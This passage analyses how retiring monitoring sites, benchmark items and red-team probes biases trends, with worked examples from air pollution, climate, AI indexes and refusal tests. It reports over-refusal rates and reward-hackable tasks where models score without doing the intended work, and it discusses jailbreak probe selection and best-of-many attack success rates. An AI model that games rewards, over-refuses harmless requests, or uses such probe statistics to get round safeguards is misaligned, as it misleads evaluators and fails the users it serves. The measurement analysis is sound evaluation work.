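So the closures did not create or conceal the fall in smoke. In an official report for 1999–2000, AEA Technology found a strong correlation between the network's readings and total UK emissions over 37 years. This supports a real decline but can't rule out a bias of this size, because an average that ended 13% or even 40% too high would still have fallen along with emissions.

The bias matters more when estimating the pollution level in a particular year. If health researchers use the surviving sites to estimate the whole population's exposure, a 40% error in the average becomes a 40% error in exposure, even though it changes the thirty-year decline by only about 3 percentage points. Applying the surviving sites' failure rate to the closed sites would also bias an estimate of how many places exceed a legal limit.

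Officials later used different sets of sites for national statistics and for checks against the European limits. Defra's *Network Objectives* records that 204 sites operated during some or all of 1997–98. The checks used all of them, while the statistics used a "core" subset of 141, which officials selected to represent major population centres across the country, as an independent review had recommended. Choosing a core subset can stop the remaining hot spots from dominating the national average, but it can't supply the readings missing from sites that closed. It also changes the target population, since a sample of major population centres would not represent rural air.

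### Why enforcement favours polluted sites

An agency that enforces a limit has to find the places most likely to exceed it. In the simplest case, it only needs the highest reading in an area. Suppose a county has two monitors, which read 20 and 30 units. Closing the lower one doesn't affect enforcement, because the county's maximum stays at 30, but it raises the average from 25 to 30. If pollution then falls by 10% everywhere, the remaining monitor will read 27. The maximum correctly shows a 10% improvement, but the published average misleadingly shows an 8% increase from the original 25.

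US regulations explicitly allow this kind of closure. The closure conditions mentioned earlier are in section 58.14(c) of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations and apply to monitors that state and local agencies run under national air quality standards. A regional administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can approve a closure that meets any one of these conditions, as long as the network still satisfies its minimum design requirements.

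The condition that requires five years of compliance and a low forecast risk applies to seven pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles. The forecast depends partly on how much past readings varied, so if two monitors have the same average and trend, the one with steadier readings is easier to close.

An agency can't use this condition to close a monitor required by an official plan for meeting or maintaining the standard. It also can't close the only monitor in certain problem areas if the area's plan uses a measured concentration to trigger emergency action.

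The two-monitor example resembles the condition for shutting down a monitor that consistently reads lower than another in its county, which applies to carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and coarser particles. Any pollution controls due to start or stop in the next five years must affect both locations similarly, so that the monitor left running still reads higher. This requirement protects the county's maximum reading but not its average.

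A county can lose even its last monitor for a pollutant if that monitor has recorded no violations for five years and the state has an approved, reproducible way of representing the county's air without one. Other conditions depend less on low readings. For example, an agency may move a monitor a short distance if it can't continue at the old site for reasons outside the state's control, such as losing access to the land. The EPA can also approve other closures case by case. The rule doesn't include figures on how often agencies use each condition, so it shows that closures can leave the more polluted sites in place, but not how far US averages have shifted as a result.

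Another provision could lead agencies to close their more polluted sites instead. Agencies may run "special purpose" monitors, which don't count towards the minimum network, and may switch them off without EPA approval. If an agency closes one within 24 months of starting it, the EPA will not declare a violation of the ozone or fine-particle standard based only on that monitor's data. An agency that finds unexpectedly high readings may therefore have a reason to close the monitor early. If agencies did this often, the average reading from the longer-running monitors would be too low.

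### Comparing each station with its own past

The number of weather stations in the main global archive of monthly land temperatures, by contrast, fell steeply in the late twentieth century, largely because compilers had gathered many old records in one-off efforts, while only some stations kept sending regular updates. Critics argued that the archive had lost too many cold stations, at high latitudes and in the mountains, and that this had produced false warming.

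The critics' objection would have been valid if climatologists had used a plain average. If a mountain station averages 5°C and a valley station 20°C, losing the mountain station raises the average from 12.5°C to 20°C. Climatologists avoid this by converting each reading to an *anomaly*, its difference from the same station's average over a fixed base period. Each station's anomalies average zero over that period, so if both stations then warm by 0.5°C, the average anomaly is 0.5°C with or without the mountain station.

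Anomalies remove the effect of permanent differences between stations, but they don't remove the effect of differences in how fast the stations warm. If the mountain warms by 1.0°C and the valley by 0.4°C, the average anomaly is 0.7°C with both stations and 0.4°C with only the valley. Losing the mountain station would then make the average understate the warming rather than exaggerate it.

Including more stations is one way to test whether the missing ones matter. Rohde, Muller and colleagues (2013), in *A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature Spanning 1753 to 2011*, used a larger sample of stations than earlier studies because of concerns about station selection. Their results after 1880 were similar to those of other groups, with land warming by about 0.9°C between the 1950s and the 2000s. This agreement suggests that the choice of stations had little effect on the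 global trend. The method benefits because temperature changes tend to be similar across large areas, so a nearby station can often replace a missing one.

Based on Shaddick and Zidek's coefficients for the smoke network, smoke levels fell over thirty years by about 77 µg/m³ (92%) at the permanent sites and about 70 µg/m³ (93%) at the others. Comparing each permanent site with its own starting level removes the initial 13% gap, but the result still depends on which sites survived. It would overstate the typical decline in micrograms and slightly understate it as a percentage.

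### When the baseline is the reason for choosing the site

Comparing each site with its own past can also create a false trend if the baseline was unusual. Wildlife surveys are vulnerable to this because biologists often start them where the species they want to study is abundant. *Site-selection bias and apparent population declines in long-term studies* (Fournier, White and Heard, 2019) examines the problem using simulations and real population data. If a population is at a temporary high when the survey begins, regression to the mean will make it appear to decline, even without any long-term change.

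Suppose that the number of birds at every site in a region fluctuates around 40, and that biologists start surveys only at sites where they count 60. On average, half of any excess over 40 carries over to the following year, so the expected yearly counts at the surveyed sites are 60, 50, 45, 42.5 and 41.25. The average across all sites in the region stays at 40, but the surveys make the population appear to have fallen by 31% in four years, with the decline slowing.

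Anomalies would not help, because they are measured from each site's inflated first count. If biologists chose more sites in the same way, the false decline would only look more certain.

Fournier and colleagues looked for signs of this bias by removing the early years from time series. In the example, a series that starts in the fourth year falls only from 42.5 towards 40, a decline of about 6%. If leaving out the first few years removes most of an apparent decline, the choice of sites is a likely cause. The test isn't conclusive, because a real decline can also be steepest at the start, for instance after habitat loss. Surveys that choose sites at random, or before anyone has counted the animals, avoid the problem.

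An agency that has to choose sites by past readings can reduce the error by using several years of data. The US closure rule does this by requiring five years of low readings. When agencies choose where to sample coarser particles more often, the same regulations direct them to give priority to the site with the highest concentration in the latest year. According to the regulations, using three years of data instead may be justified in some cases, because one anomalous year is then less likely to determine the choice.

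## What has retirement done to AI benchmarks in use?

The effect of retirement is easier to measure for benchmarks than for monitoring sites, since nobody can now measure the smoke at a site that closed in 1982. An evaluator can run the same model on the old and new versions of a benchmark and compare its scores, as long as the developer hasn't withdrawn the model. Few evaluators have published such comparisons. For most benchmarks, the evidence is less direct and shows only that a distortion is likely.

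### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation gives a rough idea of how many are candidates for retirement. Their index begins with the standard error of a score s on a test with n items:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/√n).

The usual formula divides by n instead of √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because a few very large benchmarks would otherwise have had tiny errors and looked unsaturated almost automatically. They then compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

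R = (s₁ − s₅)/√(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²), and index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Values of at least 0.7 count as high, and values of at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 29 benchmarks, 14 were in the very high group.

Benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula for the saturation index. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is very high (0.91) on a test with 500 items but only moderate (0.64) on a test with 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, but the index would have rated them less saturated even if their items were no harder to master.

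Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Citation counts did not predict saturation after adjusting for age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

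Akhtar and colleagues excluded any benchmark without a reasonably current leaderboard, so their 60 benchmarks were already a selected sample. If developers stop running a benchmark once it is saturated, its leaderboard goes out of date and the study excludes it. The share of saturated benchmarks among all once-popular ones may therefore be higher than 29 in 60. The comparison by age may also understate the difference, because the old benchmarks that people still run are probably the ones that still distinguish between models.

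Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that had appeared in training data. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9. Retiring saturated benchmarks will therefore tend to remove flawed ones too, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether saturation or the flaws mattered.

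Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *stagnated* when its index is high because the top models cluster well below the maximum score. Its scores may spread out again after a technical advance. In slides about the study, they give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. Dropping it during the plateau would have hidden the progress that followed.

### Missing scores in public tables

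Developers often retire a benchmark without saying so, by leaving it out of the results for their next model. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) collected published scores for Indian models and for four leading ones (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max). They found no scores for the four leading models on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The strongest Indian model, Sarvam-105B, had scores on both, but not on the newer versions of ARC-AGI.

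The table compares Sarvam-105B's score on each benchmark with the highest score reported for any of the four leading models. Scores are in per cent. GPQA Diamond is a test of scientific reasoning. The last two rows are calculated from the scores above them.

| Benchmark | Best leading model | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | – | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | – | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 78.7 |
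| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5 | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2 | – |
| Mean of all reported scores | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Mean of the three shared benchmarks | 83.5 | 57.2 |

Averaging each column gives a gap of about 2.5 points, but on the three benchmarks with scores in both columns, the gap is 26.3 points. Most of the difference between the two gaps comes from missing scores. Sarvam-105B has its highest scores on the two tests that the leading developers no longer report, and it has no score on a very hard test for which the leading models do. No single leading model averages 83.5%, because their column takes the best scores from different models.

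Agarwal and Jain point out that when a benchmark score is missing, the developer may never have run the test or may have kept the result private. In both cases, whether a score is missing is related to what it would likely be. A leading model with no MMLU score would almost certainly do well on the test, so nobody should fill the gap with an average value or treat it as a sign of weakness.

Independent evaluators do not necessarily fill these gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and the programming test LiveCodeBench as retired from the company's active reporting. The company removed the last three from its Intelligence Index in January 2026, although, according to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited them in their marketing. Readers can see when a series of scores ends, but they can more easily miss a change in a composite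 index, which continues under the same name with different components.

### One model on two versions of an index

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index twice within a week in September 2026, just as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the release date, 3 September, when the current version was 4.1.1, the company gave Astra a score of 61, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog. A few days later, it gave the same model a score of 53 on version 4.3.

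Three other models have scores on both versions. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 66 is calculated from the statement that Astra scored 5 points lower.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The four models' scores fell by different amounts, so a reader can't continue the old series by adding a constant to the new scores. Sol fell by 14 points and Astra, OpenAI's new model, by only 8. Astra was no better than Sol, its predecessor, on version 4.1.1, but 6 points better on version 4.3. Rounding to whole numbers could explain at most 2 points of that change.

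Version 4.2 came first, on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It added AA-Briefcase, a test based on long office projects, with 15% of the total weight, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, with 10%. It also corrected answer keys in one test and extended the time limit for checking programs in another, so that slow but correct code would no longer fail. On this version, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol.

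Version 4.3 replaced τ³-Banking, a test of conversational agents, with AutomationBench-AA, which covers office workflows across several applications. It also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer terminal, with the harder version 4.0. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra led Sol by 6 points and tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

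A component's contribution to the gap between two models is its weight multiplied by the difference in their scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. At a weight of 10%, that difference accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's lead. GDP.pdf, with scores of 33.2% and 28.2%, adds 0.5. On AA-Briefcase, Astra led by about 85 points on an Elo scale, which rates models by comparing them in pairs. Under the conversion formula the company later published, that would add 0.6 points. So about half of the lead came from three tests that had not been in the index a week earlier, though one of them was an update of an older test.

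The change therefore reflects the whole revision, not just the retirement of GPQA Diamond. Sol's reported score on that test was already 94.1%, so no successor could have beaten it by more than 6 points. Removing the test made room for others on which a better model could lead by more.

Neither version of the index gives the single correct measure of how much Astra improved on Sol. Artificial Analysis says the changes bring the index closer to real-world problem solving, reduce saturation and make the tests harder to game. The share of the index with private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% and then 45%. If the target population is demanding office and programming work, the 6-point gap may describe the improvement better. But comparing Sol's score of 61 on the old version with Astra's 53 on the new one is wrong, and a reader who combined figures from two news reports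 could easily do this.

The timing of the revision also depended on results. Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases, then brought some forward because the leading models were advancing so quickly. An index that is revised most when scores are rising fastest is likely to lose comparability over time in the periods that readers most want to understand.

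Smaller revisions can be almost harmless. For version 4.1.1, on 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade answers and updated one test. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

### The index after October 2026

Version 4.0 of the index, launched in January 2026, had ten components. By the release of version 5.0 in October, the index had dropped six of them, including GPQA Diamond and the instruction-following test IFBench, and replaced the other four with revised versions.

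One of these is CritPt, a test of physics reasoning. The current index uses 40 of its 70 problems. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had each solved on all five attempts. A problem was unlikely to be left out because of lucky answers. If each model had a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of 35 successes in a row would be 2.5%.

The effect on a trend depends on which models someone compares. Suppose a current model solves all 30 of the omitted problems and 20 of the 40 in the hard subset. It scores 71.4% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. An older model solves 15 of the omitted problems and 4 of the others, so it scores 27.1% and 10%. The improvement is 44.3 points on the full set but only 40 on the hard subset. The next model can't gain points on the omitted problems, because the current model already solves them all, but earlier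 models made much of their progress on those problems.

Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 problems and reports the full set as a separate test, so anyone can compare models on it while the index uses the hard set. When the company adopted improvements to CritPt's grading in November, it regraded every model to keep old and new results comparable.

The effect of revising AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is harder to work out. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. These changes push scores in different directions, so we can't tell whether the revision raised or lowered scores overall without testing the same model on both versions. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

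### Faster progress on a revised set of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a revised set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and research. It compared the trend on the two sets over the same periods:

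| | Old task set | Revised task set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time of the horizon since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Since 2023, the time horizon grew about 4.6-fold a year on the old tasks and about 6.9-fold a year on the revised ones. Measured growth was faster on the revised tasks because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%.

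METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but a separate comparison suggests that this mattered less than changing the tasks. When both sets of tasks were run on the new software, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes on the old tasks and 5 on the revised ones, while the horizon of OpenAI's later model o3 rose from 78 minutes to 119. The ratio of o3's horizon to GPT-4o's therefore rose from 13 to about 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed, from 59 minutes to 57. All these estimates are uncertain. The interval for o3 on the revised tasks runs from 73 to 201 minutes, so some of the changes may be noise.

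Retirement was only a small part of the revision, in which METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and updated 53. The removals and updates could push scores either way, judging by METR's reasons for them. Some tasks had confusing descriptions or incorrect scoring, so models may have failed them unfairly. Others were easy to *reward-hack*, meaning a model could get a high score without doing the intended work. Removing a confusing task will tend to raise scores, while removing one that models can cheat on will tend to lower them.

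METR also re-estimated how long 26 of the 53 updated tasks take people. This can change a model's time horizon even if the model passes and fails exactly the same tasks as before. The long tasks are especially prone to this problem, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. METR's comparison covers all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the 15 removals contributed. METR has published its data for both task sets, so the effect of the removals could be calculated separately.

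METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier scores. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the test software, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The two doubling times therefore come from overlapping but different sets of models, which could account for some of the difference between them.

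METR had no new estimates for models from before 2023, so for the trend since 2019 it combined its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new figures for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is reassuring about the long trend, although the earliest points could not have moved.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and describes this as a natural result of updating them without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time since 2023 is just inside the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks. The two sets share many tasks, so the two estimates should usually be closer together than the interval suggests.

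### Removals that begin with failures

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has had more influence than any measured change in the benchmark's scores. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, or 27.6%. If 59.4% of those are faulty, that is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so it gives no estimate of how many incorrect fixes had passed.

If a model passed 400 of the 500 problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, removing those 82 would raise its score from 80% to 95.7%. This jump is hypothetical, because OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of publishing a trimmed version and continuing the series. Akhtar and colleagues cite the case as an example of a plateau caused by faults in the evaluation rather than by a limit on what models can do.

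Epoch AI instead revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. Each of these is worth 2.3 percentage points, so removing or correcting a handful can change a score as much as a new model does. The direction of any bias would depend on whether the checkers examined the problems that models had solved as closely as the ones that models had failed.

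Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions against existing models before release, rather than retiring them afterward. It warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. One reason is that a model that failed a question during screening may pass it by luck on the next attempt, so its score can rise through regression to the mean alone.

In October 2026, the Artificial Analysis index replaced the same benchmark with HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, HLE-Diamond's makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities. The index had used 2,158 text-only questions, but 272 of the new ones include images, so scores now also depend on the ability to process images. Artificial Analysis gives models without that ability only the text and grades them on all 1,000 questions.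 If such a model answered 60% of the text-only questions correctly and none of those with images, it would score 43.7%. A model's lower score on the new version could therefore partly reflect missing image input.

### Looking for faults in the pattern of answers

An audit can start from items whose results don't fit the pattern of the rest of the benchmark, instead of from failures. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for such items in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass is suspicious, whatever its average score.

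The method starts with an assumption that most benchmark reports make without stating it, that a model's mean score contains everything the results can reveal about its ability. Truong and colleagues show that, if this holds and results on different items are independent once ability is fixed, the chance that a model succeeds on an item must follow the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory:

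P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − z))),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A higher θ raises the chance of success on every item. Across a group of models with different abilities, success on one item should therefore go with success on the others. If an item has a negative correlation with the rest, either the assumption is wrong or something is wrong with the item.

Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 language models on each. They estimated each item's average correlation with all the others, then sent the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark to reviewers. In the best case, the reviewers confirmed substantive flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%). Truong and colleagues also used the method to find 16 faulty questions in GSM8K that an earlier revision had missed.

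Many of the faults were in the grading. One GSM8K question asks how much someone paid for popsicles and ice cream, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When the researchers had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, with people checking its judgments, they found about 30 invalid. In roughly 28 of those, the question was usable but the grading was at fault. Maintainers can correct such faults without removing the question, so the mix of questions doesn't have to change.

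GSM8K also shows how much a revision can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original benchmark and second from the top after an earlier team revised it. The change is so large partly because GSM8K is saturated. When most models solve nearly every valid question, much of their order depends on the faulty ones.

The method can't detect a wrong answer key that makes every model fail an item, which is the kind of error an audit of failures is best at finding. The results on that item don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The same is true if a lenient grader passes every model. The method can reveal items where the grader treats models inconsistently, but reviewers still need to check some of the items that all models pass or fail.

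Detection also needs many different models. It improved as Truong and colleagues added models of different sizes and from more organisations, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten developers. A new benchmark with results from five models would give unreliable correlations, especially if the models had similar training data and made the same mistakes.

Deleting the flagged items without a review could introduce a new bias. A negative correlation means that better models tend to do worse on an item. Suppose a new model gains 20 points on 95 items but loses 40 on the other 5. Its average gain is 17 points on all 100 items and 20 points without those 5. The higher figure is the better one if the 5 items are broken, but if they test a separate skill that has got worse, deleting them hides the loss. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that valid items can correlate negatively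 when a benchmark measures several abilities, and they use the statistics only to choose items for people to review.

One of their examples comes from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. To test whether a model will write a harmful stereotype, a prompt full of slang asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) who works in technology. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request. The researchers classify the prompt as ambiguous. Removing it would stop rewarding models for a misunderstanding, but would also remove a case in which the models that understood the request behaved less safely.

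## What changes when the retired items are red-team probes?

The *success rate* of a red-team probe is the share of tries on which it elicits unsafe behaviour, such as help with a crime, as judged by a person or an automatic grader. A higher rate means a less safe model, so the biases change sign. Retiring probes that a model always refuses raises its average success rate and makes it look more dangerous, whereas retiring solved benchmark items lowers its average score and makes it look less capable.

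Developers retire probes when they have fixed the weakness the probes exposed or when every recent model refuses them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a standard set of forbidden requests that recent models handle almost perfectly. OpenAI concluded that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. Testers keep other probes because they have already produced harmful output, which makes them seem more useful than probes that never have.

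### Keeping the probes that worked

Suppose a tester has 1,000 probes, each with a 2% chance of success on a given model. The tester tries each once and gets about 20 successes, then keeps the successful probes as a compact test and discards the rest. The success rate on this test is 100% on the recorded responses.

A second model, exactly as vulnerable as the first, then takes the compact test. Each probe again has a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.4, and the chance that all 20 fail is 67%. The second model looks far safer, although a full run would have shown about 2% for both. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean. Rerunning the first model on the 20 probes would expose the error, because its rate would also fall to about 2%.

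The fall is smaller if some probes work reliably. If 10 of the 1,000 succeed every time and the other 990 succeed 1% of the time, the average is still about 2% and one pass still finds about 20 successes. Those 20 probes would succeed about 51% of the time when rerun on the first model. Their success rate on a second model would depend on how many of the ten weaknesses it shares.

Grading errors add to the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured success rate as

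TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is 2%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 2%, a pass over 1,000 probes yields 18 real successes and about 20 false ones. More than half of the "successful" probes would then be there by mistake. The errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders often mistook one model's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A set built from that model's apparent failures would make almost any other model look like an improvement.

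In practice, successful probes do carry over to other models to some extent. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, generated a pool of probes using four small open models, then compared several ways of choosing a benchmark from it. They tested each choice on models that they had not used to build it (all figures in per cent):

| How they chose the probes | Average success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Harmful goals covered |
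|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| Those that worked on the most development models | 81.8 | 71.1 | 77.5 |
| The best for each harmful goal in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 | 100.0 |

Choosing probes by their past success raised the success rate on new models by 28.7 points, so the earlier successes were not pure luck. Because that increase comes entirely from the choice of probes, the 81.8% rate does not measure how vulnerable these models are to the whole pool. The most successful probes also separated fewer pairs of models and left out more than a fifth of the harmful goals.

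Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of significant bias in their benchmarks. Comparing the new models with one another is fairer than comparing them with the four development models, whose failures determined which probes were kept. Zhang and colleagues also propose rerunning the process to produce new benchmarks as models and attacks change, though scores on successive versions would not be directly comparable.

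### Dropping the probes that stopped working

Retiring probes can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a developer fixes a weakness behind 400 of the original 1,000 probes, so that these never succeed, while the other 600 still succeed 2% of the time. The average falls from 2% to 1.2%. If the tester then retires those 400, the average returns to 2% and the series no longer shows the improvement.

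Now suppose the weakness returns in a later model, and the 400 retired probes would succeed 10% of the time. The full set would show a success rate of 5.2%, but the surviving set would still show 2%. No analysis of the surviving results can reveal the change, because nobody has run the probes that would detect it.

Some of the probes may still have worked when they were retired. A probe with a 2% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A tester needs 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

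Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's ordinary tests of harmful requests as nearly saturated. One reason Anthropic gives for keeping them is that they still help spot clear regressions from earlier models. It added harder tests alongside them.

Results from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, show the value of running both ordinary and harder tests. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that it responded harmlessly to 97.84% of ordinary requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. On the harder tests, Mythos Preview scored 99.14%, about the same as other models. If Anthropic had replaced the ordinary tests with the harder ones, this weakness might have gone unnoticed.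 But the category was new, so this is stronger evidence for keeping broad, easy tests than for keeping every old probe.

### When a harder refusal test takes over

OpenAI replaced its standard set with a harder one, called Production Benchmarks. In the GPT-5 card, it published results on both sets and said it planned to stop publishing results on the older one. The cards for later models, including *GPT-5.4 Thinking* and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), report results on the harder set. OpenAI built that set around cases in which its existing models fell short, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Lower scores on the new set than the near-perfect ones on the old set are therefore not evidence that the models became less safe.

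Within the harder set, the comparison is much better, because OpenAI reports several models on it at once. The table gives, for the Instant version of each model, the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules, for three of the eight categories and for the unweighted mean of all eight, which is calculated from the published scores:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
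|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Mean of all eight | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 85.7 |

The falls in gore and sexual content from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, but the changes in the other six categories were not. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in its products.

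A test built from old failures should favour newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *GPT 5.5* about a related OpenAI test of factual accuracy, which uses conversations where users had flagged an earlier model's errors. GPT-5.5 Instant still scored lower on the refusal test, so this kind of selection is unlikely to explain the decline. The scores also show that safety can get worse from one model to the next, so an old probe may become useful again.

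Category names are also an unreliable guide to whether a test has changed. OpenAI merged its harassment and hate tests under the name "hate", so a reader who follows that name from card to card will be comparing different sets of prompts. It also renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test, so the "gore" results continue the "violence" series.

Anthropic has revised its ordinary tests more gradually. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, mentions new policy areas and a small subset of refreshed prompts. For Opus 4.6, the company added prompts in Hindi and a category on explosives. These revisions changed the scores of models that had already been tested. Opus 4.5's harmless response rate was originally 99.78%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, but the Opus 4.6 card gives it as 99.69%. Opus 4.6's rate fell from 99.64% in its own card to 99.27% in the Mythos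 Preview comparison.

Revising the prompts doubled Opus 4.6's failure rate from 0.36% to 0.73%. That 0.37-point increase is about seven times the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 when Anthropic ran both on the same test. A trend built from the headline figure in each card would therefore mostly show changes to the test. Anthropic avoids this problem within each card by reporting earlier models' results on the revised prompts.

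The harder tests could even reverse a ranking. Anthropic also measures how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests. On the ordinary version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.68%. On the harder version, which wraps the requests in elaborate justifications, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. A series that switched versions between the two models would show a fall from 0.09% to 0.04%, hiding the rise in refusals on the ordinary version and the much larger fall on the harder one. The harder version was in English only and left out explosives, which probably helped Opus 4.6, but this can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 did so much worse.

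For harmful requests, the new version was hardly more difficult. In English, Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.11% of the ordinary requests and 99.18% of those meant to be harder. A test that replaces a saturated one may also be too easy to show change.

### An average, a single success or the worst case

For a capability benchmark, the average is often what people want to know. For safety, one success can matter more than a thousand refusals. If probes succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works in a single pass is

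1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose that 999 probes each succeed 0.1% of the time and one strong probe succeeds 50% of the time. Retirement affects the average, the chance of at least one success and the highest single success rate in different ways:

| Probes in use | Average success rate | Chance that at least one succeeds | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.15% | 81.6% | 50% |
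| The strong probe and 99 weak ones | 0.60% | 54.7% | 50% |
| The 999 weak ones | 0.10% | 63.2% | 0.1% |

Retiring 900 weak probes quadruples the average success rate but lowers the chance that at least one probe succeeds. Retiring the strong probe barely changes the average in absolute terms, but it removes the worst known weakness from the results. Even random retirement, which leaves the average unbiased, lowers the chance that at least one probe succeeds. It can also lower the highest success rate on the list but can never raise it.

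The number of tries has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attack methods, in which one had a success rate of 89% using the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, and the other had a rate of 31% using one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They argue that success rates are comparable only if the testers first define what they are measuring, including the distribution of harmful goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success.

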